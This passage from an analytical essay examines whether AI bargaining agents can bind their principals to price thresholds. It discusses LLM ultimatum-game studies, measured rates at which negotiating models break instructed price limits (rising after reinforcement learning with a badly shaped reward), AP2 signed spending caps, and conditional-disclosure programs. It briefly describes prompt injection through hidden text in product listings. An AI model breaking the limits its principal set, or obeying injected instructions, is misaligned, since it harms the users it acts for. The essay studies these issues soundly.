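### A principal who can overrule the agent

Even an agent that follows fixed instructions perfectly may not bind its principal. Suppose a buyer who values the good at 100 can accept a price that its agent has refused, but overruling the agent takes time and trouble worth 10. That loss discourages the buyer from giving in, as the forfeit does in Schelling's bet, but it is too small to stop the buyer from paying 90. A seller who expects this asks for 90. The agent refuses, and the buyer overrules it and gains nothing.

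Many agents are designed so that their principal can step in. In Liu's benchmark, for instance, Ethan's agent had to ask him about any hospital settlement between $2,650 and $3,600. If the agent turns down $3,000, the hospital can reasonably treat the refusal as a request for Ethan's approval. This arrangement protects Ethan from his agent's mistakes, and he would have to give up some of that protection to make $2,650 a binding threshold.

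A principal who expects to buy again may choose not to overrule its agent. If stepping in costs nothing, overruling a refusal at 90 gains the principal 10 today. But if the next seller hears about the reversal and asks for 90 instead of 50, the principal loses 40 on that purchase. Letting the refusal stand is better if the chance of such a purchase is more than one in four. A firm that buys supplies every week could easily meet this condition, while someone buying a house probably could not.

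Reputation does less to make a published policy binding when thousands of customers share the same agent. Sellers may judge the policy by how often customers in general overrule it. A customer who overrules the agent to accept a price of 90 gets the whole gain of 10 but bears little of the damage to the policy's reputation. The company that supplies the agent has more reason to prevent overruling, but it would also have to stop customers from going to the seller directly.

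### Whether a model's threshold is its own

If the principal does not intervene, the threshold depends on the agent. Experimenters have had language models play the responder in an ultimatum game, but a threshold measured this way is not necessarily binding.

One method is to ask the model for its threshold. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model for the smallest part of $100 it would accept, and the prompt explains that the model will reject anything lower. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) asks much the same question and also varies the persona in the prompt. These questions elicit the threshold a model would choose but do not test whether it would keep to it, because the model never has to respond to a lower offer after answering.

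The other method is to make offers and record the responses. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used sums from 2 to 10 and repeated each set-up 100 times, with some randomness in the model's answers. The paper defined the switching point as the lowest offer the model accepted more than half of the time, and used it to estimate the model's aversion to getting less than the other player.

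In the formula they use, a responder who gets x while the proposer gets a larger amount y values the deal at

x − α(y − x),

where α measures the dislike. A switching point of 2 out of 10, for example, implies that 2 − 6α is about zero, so α is about one-third. A buyer's agent with the same α would accept a gain of 12 out of a surplus of 60, which means a price of up to 88. If α were a stable feature of the model, it would act as a commitment in the same way as a person's resentment. But a principal who can change the prompt may be able to change α as well.

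A switching point also leaves out information the seller needs. Suppose an agent always accepts a price of 50 but accepts 90 only a quarter of the time. Its switching point is below 90, yet a seller whose cost is 40 earns more on average by asking for 90 (12.5) than by asking for 50 (10).

### How often agents break a stated limit

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents accept prices beyond the limit in their instructions. Five models, all from 2025, bargained as buyers and sellers against each other and against copies of themselves. The 15,000 negotiations covered 600 product listings and lasted up to ten rounds each. The instructions prohibited any deal beyond the limit and told the agent to calculate its gain before accepting.

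In 400 of the listings, a deal could benefit both sides. Every model broke its own limit in less than 1 per cent of these negotiations. In the other 200, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would break at least one side's limit. Buyers broke theirs at most 0.4 per cent of the time. Sellers broke theirs between zero (OpenAI's o3) and 2.3 per cent (GPT-4.1) of the time.

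The rates behind these averages varied widely by opponent. When o3 was the buyer and no profitable deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 23 of 200 negotiations (11.5 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19 of 200 (9.5 per cent). In these listings, neither seller did so against any of the other four buyers, each of which it also faced 200 times. A test against ordinary opponents may therefore not show how an agent will respond to a more forceful one.

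If a buyer's agent accepted 90 in 11.5 per cent of cases, a threshold of 50 would still deter a seller who could make only one offer from asking for 90, but a threshold of 41 would not. A seller who could ask for 90 first and then return to 50 would earn 14.6 on average instead of 10. This probably overstates the danger to buyers, since buyers in the experiment kept to their limits much better than sellers did.

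However, the experiment tests an easier task than keeping to a threshold. Each agent's limit equalled its valuation or cost, so an agent that broke its limit lost money. By contrast, an agent that knows the good is worth 100 and has a threshold of 50 must turn down a gain of 10 when the seller asks for 90.

The principal can make this task easier by telling the agent only that the limit is 50. The agent then has no reason to think that buying at 90 would be worthwhile. But this doesn't help if the principal can overrule the agent, because the principal still knows the valuation.

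### How training changes an agent's limits

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They first taught the models to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The table shows how often the 8B model, as a seller, broke its limit when no profitable deal existed. Each figure comes from 400 negotiations.

| Stage of training | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
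|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| After imitation | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.00% | 6.50% |

The larger model's rate never rose above 0.25 per cent. Bergemann and colleagues trace the smaller model's relapse to the reward. The outcome-based part was positive for a profitable deal but zero for both a loss-making deal and no deal. The reward therefore encouraged closing deals but did little to discourage bad ones. The researchers propose an explicit penalty for breaking the limit.

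A penalty for losses would not stop the agent from exceeding a threshold of 50, though, because a buyer with a valuation of 100 still profits at a price of 90. If the reward is the profit on each deal, training will favour accepting 90 unless refusing leads to a better offer. To learn a threshold, the agent would need either a direct penalty for exceeding it or training against sellers who know its policy and set their prices accordingly.

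The imitation stage produced agents that held out for better terms. The 14B model's share of the surplus as a seller rose in the deals it completed, but when a profitable deal existed, it reached agreement in only 49.3 per cent of its negotiations with GPT-4.1, down from 97.3 per cent. Its opponents did not know in advance what it would refuse, so they could not adjust their offers to avoid an impasse. Reinforcement learning raised the agreement rate to 99.0 per cent, but most of the gain in surplus disappeared. A buyer who retrains a published model can therefore change both how well it keeps to its limits and how readily it agrees.

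### Signed spending caps

When payment software enforces a spending cap, the cap doesn't depend on the agent choosing to keep to it. Google announced one system for such caps, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, now oversees its standardisation.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, preventing prompt injection is infeasible. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a product description. The designers therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and use ordinary code to check its purchases against documents called mandates. A user who will be absent during the purchase signs two of them:

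- The open Checkout Mandate can limit which items the agent buys and from which merchants. The merchant receives it.
- The open Payment Mandate can set a maximum price for one purchase or a budget for several. It goes to the company that supplies the payment credentials, and may also go to the payment network and the merchant's payment processor.

AP2 can record a price limit, but its standard format leaves that limit out of the document the merchant sees. The agent presents the mandates after the merchant has signed a checkout with a fixed price, so the merchant would normally have to name a price without knowing the limit.

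One company may fill several roles, so a merchant that processes its own payments could still see the cap and use it to set the price of a later sale. A buyer who wants the merchant to know the cap can send it separately, and developers can define new constraints for the Checkout Mandate.

The agent can't alter a cap that the user has signed, but the user can approve a higher price. If a purchase does not meet the user's constraints, the merchant or the credential provider can return an error that brings the user back to approve it directly. The agent can also try again with a new open mandate, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires it to first have a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. This rule is meant to prevent duplicate purchases.

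Suppose the user signs a cap of 50 for a good worth 100 to them, and the merchant asks for 90. The credential provider refuses the payment, and the merchant calls the user back. The user can now gain 10 by approving the purchase, so a merchant who expects this has no reason to ask for only 50. The cap still limits the damage a faulty agent can cause, as intended, but it binds only the agent and not the user.

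The effect of a visible cap on the price depends on whether the user can raise it and on what else the merchant knows:

| Cap the merchant sees | Can the user raise it? | What the merchant knows about the valuation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | Nothing more | 100 |
| 50 | No | It is 100 | 50 |
| 50 | Yes | It is 100 | 100 |
| 50 | Yes | It is either 50 or 100 | 50 or 100, depending on the odds |

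In the first row, the cap equals the valuation, so a buyer who reveals it loses the whole surplus. In the second row, the cap works as a threshold. In the last row, a price of 50 earns the merchant 10 for certain, while a price of 100 earns 60 if the valuation is 100 and nothing otherwise. The merchant asks for 100 if it thinks the chance of the higher valuation is more than one in six.

If most buyers set their caps at their valuations, a cap of 50 suggests a valuation of 50, so a buyer with a valuation of 100 can bluff by setting a cap of 50. The more buyers bluff, the less merchants can infer from a low cap, and eventually the bluff stops working.

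A cap would become a real threshold only if the payment company refused the user's own request to pay more and the user had no other way to pay. The refusal would have to last as long as the merchant was willing to wait, but AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. A prepaid wallet containing 50 would meet none of these requirements if the user could top it up or use an ordinary card instead.

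### Revealing a valuation only to a bound counterpart

Binding programs can also protect a buyer who wants to reveal its valuation. Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be 60 or 100. If the seller asks for 60, it earns 20. If it asks for 100, it earns 60 half of the time, or 30 on average, so it asks for 100. A buyer with a valuation of 60 then doesn't buy, and the two sides miss out on a surplus of 20.

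The buyer could prevent this by proving its valuation, but the seller would then charge that amount. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that the buyer's program reveal the valuation only if the seller's program is bound not to exploit it. For example, the seller's program might commit to charging 55 to a buyer who proves a valuation of 60 and 90 to one who proves a valuation of 100.

| | No disclosure | Conditional disclosure |
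|---|---|---|
| Gain of a buyer with a valuation of 60 | 0 | 5 |
| Gain of a buyer with a valuation of 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Seller's average gain | 30 | 32.5 |
| Average surplus lost | 10 | 0 |

The mechanism has three steps:

1. After learning their types, both sides submit programs at the same time. Each program determines what to disclose and how to act, depending on the other side's program.
2. Each program checks the other. If it finds the program it expects, it discloses its owner's type. Otherwise it discloses nothing.
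3. If both programs are as expected, they carry out the agreed deal for those types. If one side has submitted something else, the other side's program punishes it by holding its payoff as low as possible.

If the seller substitutes a program that would charge the full valuation, the buyer's program neither reveals the valuation nor trades. The seller then earns nothing instead of 32.5.

The programs respond to each other's code because rules based on each other's decisions could be circular, with neither program able to decide until the other had. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) describes an earlier approach from a 1971 book by Howard, who allowed only one player at a time to respond to the other's action.

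Conditional disclosure is most useful when a party can't prove one fact without revealing another. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from research on war, one country offers to divide a territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. If the second country refuses, and the first thinks a strong army is sufficiently unlikely, it will offer too little for a strong country to accept, and war follows. With conditional disclosure, the second country can admit inspectors once the first is bound not to attack the weak point.

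DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that their mechanism can support any achievable outcome in which each type expects at least as much as it could secure under the harshest punishment, including all such outcomes that waste no surplus. Forges's similar 2013 theorem, for players who cannot prove their types, also requires that no type gain by posing as another. The deal in the table fails that test, because a buyer with a valuation of 100 could claim 60, pay 55 and gain 45 instead of 10. Proof of the buyer's valuation removes this problem.

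The theorem does not determine how the parties divide the surplus. Either side can hold the other to zero by refusing to trade, so equilibrium programs can give nearly everything to the buyer or nearly everything to the seller. If the two sides submit programs written for different deals, both programs punish and there is no sale. The same could happen if both sides wanted the same deal but wrote their programs slightly differently, because the programs in the theorem cooperate only with an exact match.

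To address this sensitivity, DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct programs based on Oesterheld's work on "robust" program equilibrium. The programs form an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can expect to gain more than a small amount by switching to another program.

The result relies on demanding assumptions. The parties must agree on the initial odds of each type, and they need a shared source of randomness if the deal involves chance. Each side must be able to inspect the other's program and trust that it will run as written. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton called such abilities "inaccessible to current systems" and presented their theorem as an upper limit on what transparency and commitment could achieve.

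They also assume that a party can prove its type and cannot fake it. This assumption is hard to satisfy when the type is a valuation. A signed spending cap of 60 proves that the user authorised a payment of up to 60, but a user who values the good at 100 could sign the same cap and pay 55.

The seller's program has to meet the same conditions as the buyer's published threshold. If the program's owner can overrule it after it receives the buyer's valuation of 100, the owner can withdraw the price of 90 and ask for 100. Even if the owner honours the price of 90, the owner could use a record of the valuation to charge the buyer more for the next purchase, unless the seller's commitment covers later sales.
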